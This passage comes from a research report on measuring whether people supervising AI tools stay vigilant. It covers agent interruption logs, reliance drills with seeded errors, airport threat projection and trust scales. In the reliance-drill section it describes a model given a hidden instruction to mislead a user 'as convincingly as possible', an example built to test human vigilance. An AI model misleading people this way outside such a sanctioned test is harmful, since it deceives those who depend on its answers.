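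The increase in interruptions is also hard to interpret because it is counted per turn, and some turns contain more actions than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical prompt led to about five actions in sessions with novices and 12 in sessions with experts. Expertise in that study means knowledge of the task, not experience with the tool. If the same numbers applied to new and experienced users, new users, who interrupt 5% of turns, would interrupt about once per 100 actions, and experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, would interrupt about 0.75 times. Experienced users would then interrupt a quarter less often per action, even though they interrupt nearly twice as often per turn.

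Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy reported more approvals without close review and were not significantly more likely to use any of the safeguards in the survey. This counts against the idea that developers usually compensate for greater autonomy with stronger protection. But the analysis did not compare autonomy with how closely developers watched the agent, so they could still have been monitoring it.

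It can also be reasonable to intervene less when an agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Overall, the evidence makes it plausible that many experienced users have changed how they supervise agents, but it doesn't show which of them are still watching.

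### Classifying what people write to agents

People often object in writing after an agent has finished, so transcripts contain evidence that records of approvals and interruptions miss. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and linked each session to the code that the developer eventually committed, or saved to the project's history. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% they wrote to correct the agent, reject its work or report a failure.

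People pushed back about equally often whether they wrote some of the committed code themselves or left virtually all of it to the agent. This is some evidence that people who hand over the coding don't become passive. But users can report a failure without having checked anything, such as when the program crashes on launch. They also don't object to mistakes they haven't noticed, so counting objections leaves those mistakes out.

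A language model classified the 229,000 prompts because there were too many to read by hand. On 100 prompts that two people had labelled, it chose the correct label out of four 67% of the time and correctly judged whether the user had pushed back 79% of the time. In a separate check on 90 prompts, the two people, working independently, agreed on the yes-or-no answer for 94%, so an ambiguous definition probably does not explain most of the model's errors. A larger model scored 83%, but the researchers chose the cheaper one.

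With 21% of the labels wrong, the true rate of pushback could be anywhere from about 25%, if every error were a false detection, to about 67%, if every error were a missed case. It is probably closer to the measured 46% than to either extreme, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out across a large dataset. Errors are less likely to cancel out for one person with a few dozen prompts, so an employer who ranked staff by this measure could be ranking them partly by the classifier's mistakes.

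Baumann and colleagues also measured how much of the agent's code ended up in a commit, and ran a program that searches for known patterns of insecure code.

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of the agent's code that was committed | Possible vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Not applicable | 0.12 |
| The person and the agent | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| The agent (at least 99%) | 65.0% | 0.47 |

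People who left the coding to the agent kept a larger share of its code, and that code had more possible vulnerabilities. Baumann and colleagues say users may have kept more because they scrutinized the code less or because it better matched what they wanted. We can't tell which from the vulnerabilities, because code written mostly by agents could contain more of them even if everyone checked equally well. The projects may also differ, and a single rule about how projects refer to outside automation scripts accounted for a third of all the detected vulnerabilities.

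Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In SWE-chat's Claude Code data, users interrupted more often than the agent asked for clarification, which it did in about 3% of turns. The SWE-chat data came from 589 users who had installed a particular logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the tool-maker's own project. A normal intervention rate calculated from one group of users may therefore be a poor standard for another.

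Anthropic's study of expertise used a model to classify about 400,000 sessions. The model rated each user's expertise from how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. It also assessed whether each session succeeded and whether there was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests or committed code. Novices' sessions succeeded with such evidence 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Since experts also let the agent do more after each prompt, a long run of unsupervised actions isn't in itself a sign of carelessness.

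The ratings are not fully independent, however, because the same transcript provides the evidence for both expertise and success. Anthropic also could not observe whether the code worked once people used it, and passing tests are only partial evidence that it did. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. If the tests miss an error, both the developer and the researchers will count the session as a success.

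### Overridden clinical alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. Doctors override many of these alerts, and the override log is ambiguous in the same way as an approval log. A doctor may have ignored a valid warning, or may have known something about the patient that made it irrelevant.

Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts, of which doctors and other prescribers had overridden 52.6%. They then reviewed patients' charts for 600 of the overrides, using criteria they had written for when overriding each type of alert was appropriate and revised until they all agreed. Agreeing on criteria makes the verdicts more consistent, but it doesn't show that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a patient.

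On average, 53% of the overrides were appropriate, but this varied greatly by type of alert. Prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with reduced kidney function. The reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. The override rates alone would suggest that prescribers treated both types of alert the same way.

The proportion of appropriate overrides also depends on the setting. In intensive care, Wong and colleagues (2018) judged about four in five of 2,448 overrides appropriate in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. This difference supports the reviewers' judgments about which overrides were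 appropriate.

An insurer could review a sample of approved claims in the same way, with separate criteria for broken windows and disputed injuries. This would show how often the approvals were justified, but not whether the person who approved the claims had checked the drafts. Similarly, a doctor who dismissed those same allergy alerts without reading them would have been right 92% of the time.

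## Testing people with known errors

An organisation can test whether people would notice a mistake by seeding errors among the AI's outputs, rather than waiting for the AI to make one. It then knows from the start that accepting those outputs is wrong, without needing an appeal or an audit to establish it.

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that organisations routinely run reliance drills, in which an investigator secretly makes the AI's output worse and sees whether the user follows it. Many organisations already test their staff in a similar way with fake phishing emails. Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant if they follow AI advice on a problem they would solve better alone. A drill shows that someone followed bad advice, but not how well they would have done alone.

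### Running a test

The insurer would first choose mistakes, which should be serious enough to matter but not so obvious that everyone catches them. If it is unclear how bad a mistake has to be, Hunter and colleagues suggest using a range of mistakes, since missing an obvious error is stronger evidence of complacency than missing a subtle one.

Someone can put errors in the drafts by hand or instruct the model to make them. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o mini receives a hidden instruction to mislead and gives the wrong heart condition for a symptom that it usually diagnoses correctly. This method takes little effort, but the instruction also asks for an explanation that is "as convincing as possible", so a person who accepts the answer may have fallen for an argument that the model would not normally make. Real mistakes from the past avoid this problem. *If You Don't Find It Often,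 You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists with mammograms of confirmed cancers, including earlier scans that someone had read as normal although the cancer was visible in retrospect.

The next choice is how often to plant a mistake. Hunter and colleagues suggest about one email in a thousand for doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients. At that rate, a reviewer who handles 100 drafts a day would see about one planted mistake every two working weeks.

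The insurer should then place the errors at random across files, times of day and reviewers, so that no one gets all the hard ones. Safety may limit how random the placement can be. Hunter and colleagues would sensibly let some doctors suspend the drills when the risk is too high, but the tests would then miss some of the busiest periods, when people may check least.

The software has to record whether the reviewer caught the planted error, not just whether they changed something. It should also record which documents they opened. It should record how they treated correct drafts too, because a reviewer who rejects every draft will catch every planted error.

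If the reviewer approves the wrong draft, the software must stop it from reaching the claimant. In the mammogram study, the hospital's system kept the inserted cases out of the official record. Hunter and colleagues suggest blocking all outgoing emails during a drill. The claim behind a seeded draft is usually real, so the reviewer then needs the original draft to decide the claim properly. Hunter and colleagues think drills on live systems are always too risky for work such as nuclear command and control, and would run them only in a training environment.

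Finally, the insurer tells the reviewer about the test. Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing because people may overreact and start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They would start with a warning and send only people who keep missing errors to a course. If many people miss the same errors, Hunter and colleagues suggest changing the process or, in extreme cases, removing the AI.

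Hunter and colleagues outline a trial but didn't run any drills. About 150 medical students would answer questions alone, with AI advice, or with AI advice and one or two drills. Comparing the last two groups would show whether drills reduce overreliance or make people reject good advice as well as bad. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command resembles a single drill, but it didn't test whether drills change behaviour.

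### Threat images in airport baggage

Airports have long tested security screeners in this way during real work. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was projected. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it, since the bag could also contain a real threat. European Union rules require more training for screeners who detect too small a share of the projected threats.

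*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners caught 79% of these items. After adjusting for factors such as the type and difficulty of the test, the odds of catching an item were about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in a screener's projection score. If one screener caught 79% of items, a screener who scored one standard deviation higher would be expected to catch about 85%.

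This is good evidence that performance on seeded errors can predict performance on a more realistic test. But screeners did better on the projected threats than on the smuggled ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean someone would catch 90% of real threats. Scores also rose over the four years until many screeners were close to the maximum, which made it harder to tell them apart. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of the images each year.

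The scores also leave out each screener's false alarms, because the system didn't record them separately from stops for bags that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. An insurer could avoid this gap by counting how many correct drafts each reviewer rejects.

The X-ray machines in this study had no automated explosive detection, so the screeners were searching for threats themselves rather than checking an AI's judgment. The results support seeding as a way to measure detection, but they don't show how much anyone relied on AI.

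### Sorting people with two probe questions

*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) used seeded errors to measure reliance on AI directly. The paper calls these errors probe questions and notes that they are similar to reliance drills. Participants played a doctor who had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible. Each alien was a logic puzzle, with symptoms and rules that pointed to a medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a passable one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

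During the first ten minutes, every fourth question was a probe with a deliberately wrong recommendation. The researchers randomly gave each participant easy or hard probes, with the recommendation shown either before or after the participant's first answer. They ranked the 147 participants by how often each followed recommendations that were not the best, and labelled the top half "overreliers".

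After two probes, which took about six minutes, the researchers could predict a person's label with 92% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding response times, overall reliance on the AI and personality scores didn't improve the prediction. As the researchers had expected, easy probes worked better than hard ones, because many people follow the AI on hard questions, but those who make an effort usually notice its mistakes on easy ones.

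The 92% is probably too optimistic for new situations. The label came from the same ten minutes as the probes, and apparently counted the probes themselves. On average, participants reached the eleventh question after eight minutes, so there can't have been many other bad recommendations in that period. The figure also seems to be for the best type of probe, which only about a quarter of participants saw. And because the label depends on rank, half of any group would be labeled overreliers, even if everyone in it were careful.

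A second experiment, with 526 people, gives better evidence that the probes measured something useful. The researchers sorted people after two easy probes, then varied the help they received. People labelled overreliers were three percentage points more accurate than the AI under a policy that hid its wrong recommendations, but three to ten points less accurate than the AI under the other policies. Everyone else did about equally well under every policy.

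But people with the same label did not always behave the same way later. In the first experiment, people not labelled overreliers followed 22% of wrong recommendations in the second half. In the second experiment, people also not labelled overreliers followed 41% under the policy designed for them, which usually showed the recommendation before they answered. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the people in the second experiment had less time to learn to verify the AI's answers before the format changed. An employer who changes how the software presents advice would therefore need to test people again.

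### Rare errors are easier to miss

Seeding errors makes errors more common, which can itself make people better at finding them. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

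Evans and colleagues found a similar difference among radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's normal screening work, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the hospital's 14 participating radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports an even larger difference in a game where players search baggage for illegal items.

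| Search task | Found when rare | Found when more common |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues' experiment | 70% (1% of images) | 93% (50% of images) |
| Mammograms | 70% (about 1% of cases) | 88% (50% of cases) |
| Baggage game | 27% (under 0.15% of the time) | 92% (over 1% of the time) |

The two settings in the mammogram comparison differed in more than how rare cancer was, because the radiologists also knew that the laboratory cases weren't real patients. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less motivated in the laboratory, yet they missed fewer cancers there.

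It is also unclear whether these misses reflect complacency. Evans and colleagues suggest that people need more evidence before reporting something rare, which is often reasonable. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes instead that people mentally disengage when there is little to find, which is closer to complacency. A reviewer could miss a seeded error for either reason.

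If the insurer plants many errors, its reviewers may become more watchful, and their test scores will then overstate how well they normally check. The effect may also outlast the test. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which airport screeners were better at finding threats when threats were common, and continued to do better when they became rare again.

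A low seeding rate reduces this problem. If 2% of the insurer's drafts are wrong, one seeded error per thousand drafts raises the error rate only to about 2.1%. If the AI made only one mistake per thousand drafts, the same seeding would double the error rate. As AI becomes more accurate, the insurer has to choose between testing people less often and changing their working conditions more.

The increase in vigilance may also be limited to errors that resemble the known ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar shapes and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. In an experiment where one letter appeared in 80% of the extra trials and the other in 20%, students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets, compared with 68.0% without the extra trials. Eye tracking showed that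 they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen more often, and that they didn't inspect more shapes before giving up.

In another of the experiments, all the extra trials contained the same letter, and students didn't get better at finding the other one. Detection improved when the two letters appeared equally often. This fits Bahner and colleagues' finding that people who had experienced one kind of failure didn't check more for another. Varying the errors would reduce this bias and show the insurer more accurately what the reviewer can catch.

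### People who look for the tests

Reviewers who know about the tests may look for signs of a test instead of signs of a mistake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected threats from the airport where they worked. After adjusting for how they chose the images, the researchers estimated that 34% of projected threats had visible flaws or showed something unrealistic. For example, a threat might pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no one would hide it. These problems affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those projected onto bags.

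A screener who has learned to spot these flaws could score well without being good at finding real weapons. Seeded drafts could have similar flaws if, for example, a person edits one sentence and leaves it inconsistent with the rest, or the software takes longer to load them.

Tests can stay realistic without hiding the whole programme. The radiologists in the mammogram study had agreed to take part, but they were told a case was inserted only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. None of them reported recognising an inserted case. The inserted scans were real, with fictitious names and matching records, and each radiologist saw only about eight over nine months.

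Even an undetectable test can change behaviour if people know that testing takes place. Hunter and colleagues worry that staff will become anxious if they might be tricked at any moment. Reviewers may also check more than they would without the programme. If the insurer keeps the programme permanently, the scores at least show how people work under it, but not how they would work without it.

### Long series of artificial tasks

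Laboratory tests may create the complacency they measure. A typical experiment has people make dozens of similar, low-stakes decisions in a row, and they may stop trying because they are bored. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested this with 47 participants, who read 50 short biographies and chose the occupation of the person in each from five options. An AI suggested an answer each time and was wrong once in every block of five. One group did all 50 in a single session, while the other did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart.

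In the single-session group, the fitted trend shows people following about 47% of the wrong suggestions in the first block and 60% in the last. Time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks, so harder biographies towards the end can't explain the trend.

Shorter sessions didn't help, as they should have if the long session was to blame. In one analysis, people with short sessions followed significantly more wrong suggestions, but comparing each person's average showed no significant difference. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short ones may have been just as tiresome. People may also come to trust an AI more over time, however the tasks are arranged. Zhang and colleagues don't settle on a cause, and the study had too few participants to rule out either explanation.

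Planting errors in ordinary work avoids giving people a long series of artificial cases, though the work itself may be just as repetitive. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes and saw the projected threats over months. The insurer could also compare catch rates early and late in a shift, as Zhang and colleagues compared them across blocks.

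### Separating skill from effort

Missing a seeded error shows only that a person failed to catch that kind of error on that occasion. They may not have read the draft, or they may have read it carefully without knowing that the policy excludes flood damage. In the second case, telling them to pay more attention won't help. Swaroop and colleagues used easy probes, so a person who misses one is less likely to lack the skill to catch it, but passing them is weak evidence that someone would catch a hard error.

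An unaided control condition tests for lack of skill. The insurer randomly assigns reviewers to get the same claim with either the wrong draft or no draft. If reviewers without a draft often make the same mistake, the AI isn't the main reason for it.

Suppose reviewers approve 40% of wrong drafts for each of two kinds of error:

| | Missed exclusion | Wrong amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong draft approved | 40% | 40% |
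| Same mistake without a draft | 30% | 5% |
| Difference due to the draft | 10 points | 35 points |
| Switching probability (α) | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The last row uses the earlier equation for accepting a wrong output, with unaided accuracy (θ) at 0.70 and 0.95. Reviewers miss both errors equally often, but they would have missed most of those exclusions anyway, while the draft causes nearly all the missed wrong amounts. The control also measures how accurate people are alone on the files the AI gets wrong, which the earlier estimate of α lacked.

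However, the difference due to the draft isn't all lack of effort. In Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft simulation, the unaided students' success showed that lack of skill explained little of the aided students' errors. But only the record of which readings students opened showed that most of those who were misled had not skipped the checks.

Another way to test for skill is to show people the same errors when they are watching for errors. All six radiologists in the laboratory session found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in normal work, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. A competent reader who expected to find cancer could evidently see those seven. Differences in skill may have mattered more for the other eight.

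The insurer could similarly have reviewers check a set of drafts seeded with errors, after telling them that half the drafts are wrong. Errors they catch only after the warning suggest a lack of vigilance, while errors they still miss suggest a lack of skill. The insurer would also have to count the correct drafts they reject, because a warning can make people more willing to object without making them better at spotting mistakes. Their performance in that session wouldn't be a fair standard for ordinary work, since an AI that is wrong half the time warrants far more checking than one that is wrong on 2% of drafts.

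## Comparing log-based estimates with stated trust and attention

Seeded errors directly test whether a reviewer catches mistakes, but they have to be rare, so results come slowly. Asking reviewers how much they trust the AI, or recording where they look, is much quicker, and researchers often check log-based estimates against measures like these. If an estimate disagrees with one of these measures, the estimate may be wrong, or they may measure different things.

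### Questionnaires, ratings and eye tracking

The most common trust questionnaire for AI has 12 items and comes from a scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) reports that people gave a trustworthy AI higher trust scores and lower distrust scores than an untrustworthy one. But the seven trust items and five distrust items formed separate groups that weren't exact opposites, so a single total mixes trust and distrust. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) reports that trust scales can also differ from one another. An analyst who reports that a log measure "correlates with trust" therefore needs to name the scale.

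A long questionnaire usually provides one score for a whole session. To track changes within a session, researchers ask for a single rating after each task, such as a number from 0 to 10. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires for people who use generative AI, describes a compromise, a three-item trust scale that still responded to changes in a system's trustworthiness. It also describes a behaviour questionnaire that separates reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. Thoughtless use is closer to complacency than trust is, but people may not notice it in themselves.

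Complacency-potential scales try to measure a person's general tendency to check automation too little. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the original scale in 1993, and people who scored high on it unexpectedly detected more failures. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, point out that the original scale mainly covers trust in particular technologies. One item, for example, is about feeling safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

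Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items and tested them on 475 people online. The items formed two scales, one about using automation to ease a heavy workload and one about monitoring it. Only the monitoring scale was related to how often people said they would check an automated system in imagined situations. Its correlation with complacency in those situations was −0.42, the strongest of any scale in the study. But both measures were self-reports from the same survey, so anyone who wanted to appear conscientious could score well on both.

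Eye tracking records where people look and for how long, without relying on what they say about themselves. Merritt and colleagues cite several studies in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated task. They also cite two failed attempts to prevent complacency by moving that task to the centre of the screen. This fits Manzey and colleagues' finding that people can look at a reading without taking it in.

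### Trust ratings and the next decision

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether a person's trust rating predicts their next decision. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions, with 30 problems each. On every problem, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

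When doctors had first chosen a different diagnosis from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust seems to have made doctors more willing to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

The experiment behind these figures had 20 doctors, who together saw only about 170 wrong diagnoses, so the difference between 26% and 8% may depend on a few cases. A few very trusting doctors may also have made most of the high-trust decisions. Asking people to rate their trust doesn't seem to have changed their behaviour much. In a separate check with science questions, people who gave ratings switched to the AI's answer in 48.6% of disagreements, compared with 49.9% for people who didn't.

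Across the three versions of the experiment, trust ratings correlated with switching at between 0.80 and 0.95. These correlations look much stronger than they would for individual decisions, because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped everyone's decisions by trust rating and correlated the ratings with each group's average switch rate. Suppose people switched 20% of the time at a trust rating of 0, and the rate rose steadily to 70% at a rating of 10. Ratings would correlate perfectly with average switch rates, but if every rating were equally common, they would correlate with individual decisions at only about 0.32. An analyst could learn from the averages how trust affects a group and still be bad at predicting what one reviewer will do with the next draft.

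### Estimating trust without asking

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate the ratings from session history. They developed five estimators on 45 sessions and tested them on another 30, which contained 900 decisions.

| Information used | Correlation with stated trust | F1 for high trust | F1 for low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy in the last five problems | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.458 |
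| The AI's accuracy so far minus the person's own | 0.248 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| A running record of the AI's successes and failures | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.447 |
| The same record, weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.430 | 0.486 | 0.423 |
| A regression model of how trust changes after each problem | 0.509 | 0.392 | 0.498 |

F1 combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of an estimator's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it flags:

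F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer's trust is high during 20 of 100 drafts, and an estimator flags 30 drafts, 12 of them correctly. Its precision is 12 ÷ 30, or 0.40, and its recall is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.60. Its F1 is 0.48, close to the best in the table, although 18 of the 30 flags are wrong. F1 also depends on how common high trust is. If trust were high during a third of the drafts, an estimator that flagged every draft would have an F1 of 0.50.

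These estimators are too inaccurate to use for labelling a person, but they aren't a fair test of what a detailed log could reveal. Four of the five don't use the person's response to the advice and mainly summarise how well the AI has done, so they have the same weakness as Guo and Yang's rule. An estimator that also used response times, edits and opened sources might do better. It might also have to work without the AI's track record, since the insurer often doesn't know whether a draft was right.

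### Trust and reliance across people

Other studies have compared people who trust an AI more with people who trust it less. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected published correlations between stated trust and dependence, which here meant turning automation on or agreeing with it. The average correlation was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in dependence. Patton and Wickens (2024) also describe the correlation across people as "quite low" in the journal version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, they found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence.

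The correlations in Patton's review ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from a group of six people. With so few people, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.97, so the low average is more informative than the wide range.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people for the experiment in *Not All Trust is the Same*. Each participant judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them, and then filled in a trust questionnaire. Stated trust correlated at 0.25 with how often participants agreed with the AI. About half of the participants had answered before seeing the advice, and in this group trust also correlated at 0.25 with how often people changed their answer. Participants who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust but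 relied on the AI just as much as the others.

In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) asked 385 people to read a description of symptoms and choose between emergency care, a non-emergency appointment and self-care. The participants then saw a language model's advice and chose again. The researchers compared trust with switching among the 146 people whose first choice had differed from the advice.

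| Study | Measure of trust | Behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patton | Various questionnaires | Using automation or agreeing with it | 0.15 on average |
| Spillner and colleagues | Questionnaire about the AI | Agreeing with the AI | 0.25 |
| Spillner and colleagues | The same questionnaire | Switching to the AI's answer | 0.25 |
| Kopka and colleagues | General tendency to trust technology | Switching to the AI's answer | 0.07 |
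| Kopka and colleagues | Jian and colleagues' scale | Switching to the AI's answer | 0.24 |
| Kopka and colleagues | New scale about the advice itself | Switching to the AI's answer | 0.35 |

In Kopka and colleagues' data, the correlation rose as the questions became more specific. The difference between 0.24 and 0.35 is small for a sample of 146, but the correlation of 0.07 suggests that an employer would learn little by asking staff how much they trust technology in general.

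Each person in that study made only one decision with advice. The correlation of 0.35 is close to the 0.32 for individual decisions in the example above, where the averages correlated perfectly. So the very high correlations in *Adjust for Trust* and the modest ones in this study could reflect much the same relationship.

### Noisy measures

A weak correlation between a log measure and stated trust could mean that the log measure is poor, or that trust is the wrong thing to compare it with. The measure may be poor because it is noisy. If each of Spillner and colleagues' participants had the same 73% chance of agreeing with the AI on every case, their agreement rates over 15 cases would still have varied by luck, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 12.5 points. Luck would contribute less if nearly everyone agreed with the AI on certain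 cases, but it may still account for much of the variation that trust didn't explain.

A measure's reliability, in the statistical sense, is how consistent its results are when someone repeats it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unreliable measures weaken correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Judging by the averages that Spillner and colleagues report, people who answered first disagreed with the AI on only about six cases each, so their switch rates were noisy as well. If the switch rate had a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.25 would imply a true correlation of about 0.37. That is still well below what we would expect if trust and switching were the same thing.

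The insurer could check for noise by calculating each reviewer's switch rate separately for odd- and even-numbered drafts. If the two sets of rates hardly correlate, the measure is too noisy to correlate well with anything else. If they correlate strongly with each other but not with trust, the log is measuring something stable other than trust.

### Trust as the wrong criterion

Even perfect measures of trust and reliance needn't agree, because reliance depends on more than trust. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when they had high trust in it and low confidence in themselves. So two reviewers who trust the AI equally may rely on it to different degrees if one is more experienced.

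Switching from one's own answer to the AI's is reliance by definition. A low correlation with a trust questionnaire counts against calling the log measure "trust", but it doesn't show that the log failed to record reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe how some researchers count following an AI's advice as "demonstrated trust". Under that definition, a log measures trust regardless of what people say they feel.

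Noise probably explains part of the gap between stated trust and behaviour. But the known influence of self-confidence, and Spillner and colleagues' finding that people with less knowledge trusted the AI less without relying on it less, suggest that much of the gap is real. So a good measure of reliance should correlate somewhat with trust, but a very high correlation would be surprising.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

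The correlations in the table compare different people, but a manager who asks whether a reviewer has become complacent is asking about a change within one person. Correlations between people and correlations within one person can have opposite signs, as in this invented example.

| | Trust on Monday | Drafts accepted on Monday | Trust on Friday | Drafts accepted on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
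| Reviewer C | 8 | 80% | 6 | 70% |
| Reviewer D | 5 | 90% | 3 | 80% |

Each reviewer accepts fewer drafts when their own trust in the AI falls. But D trusts the AI less than C does and accepts more drafts, so an analyst who compared only the reviewers' weekly averages would conclude that trust reduces acceptance.

People also use rating scales differently. One reviewer's 7 may express the same attitude as another's 5, which weakens correlations across people but doesn't affect comparisons of one reviewer's ratings over time. To find out whether a log tracks changes in trust, the insurer would need to collect repeated ratings from each reviewer and analyse each person's changes separately. The estimates in *Adjust for Trust* don't answer this question, because the test correlations pool decisions from 30 people and so mix differences between people with changes within each person.

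### Convergent and predictive validity

Kopka and colleagues treat correlations above 0.30 as evidence that their scale is valid, and the scale's correlation with reliance was 0.35. Spillner and colleagues conclude from a correlation of 0.25 that trust and reliance are distinct. The correlations are similar, but the researchers were testing for different kinds of validity.

Convergent validity means that two measures of the same thing agree. Spillner and colleagues mention thresholds of 0.70, or sometimes 0.50, for this. Predictive validity means that a measure forecasts a later outcome, which can be quite different from what it measures. A modest correlation may be enough for predictive validity, since many things affect any outcome. For example, a reviewer's trust score could help predict missed errors without measuring the same thing as missed errors.

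Kopka and colleagues' trust questionnaire had a correlation of 0.67 with Jian and colleagues', even though the same people filled in both in the same survey. It would therefore be unreasonable to reject a log-based estimate of trust because its correlation with a questionnaire is below 0.70.

Kopka and colleagues say their scale "aims to predict" reliance, but participants filled it in after deciding whether to follow the advice. Those who had just followed the advice may have reported more trust to justify their decision. *Adjust for Trust* had better timing because it collected each rating before the decision that the rating was compared with.

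Researchers who study logs often validate their measures of behaviour against trust scales, and Kopka and colleagues validated a trust scale against behaviour. When the two are validated only against each other, a good correlation shows that they are related, but neither has been checked against what the insurer cares about, such as missed errors.

The insurer could usefully test whether adding a log-based estimate to reviewers' trust scores and past catch rates improves predictions of who will miss errors next month. Researchers call such an improvement incremental validity. Merritt and colleagues tested their monitoring scale for it and found that the scale added information beyond the older complacency scale and the other questionnaires, but the outcome was only what people said they would do.

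### Attention as a criterion

Eye tracking seems a better criterion for complacency than trust, because complacency is about how much people check the automation. Patton averaged the available correlations between trust and monitoring separately from those between trust and dependence. With one study left out, the average for monitoring was −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. But this figure combines only three correlations, two from the same 35 people and one from a group of six.

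The study that Patton left out is the most relevant to workplace logs. Its 45 participants could click to reveal more information before deciding whether to accept the automation's suggestion, much as a reviewer can open a repair estimate. Participants who trusted the automation more tended to reveal more information (a correlation of 0.35). Patton excluded the study because clicking and then interpreting new information takes more effort than a glance. That is a good reason not to average its result with the eye-tracking results, but it also means that the eye-tracking results may not apply to clicks. A reviewer who opens many documents doesn't necessarily distrust the AI.

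Workload also affects where people look. Patton describes one experiment in which people spent less time looking at the automated task as their workload rose, although their trust didn't change. In another, people looked at it less and trusted it less. A log-based estimate that tracked attention perfectly would have had no correlation with trust in the first experiment and the opposite of the expected correlation in the second.

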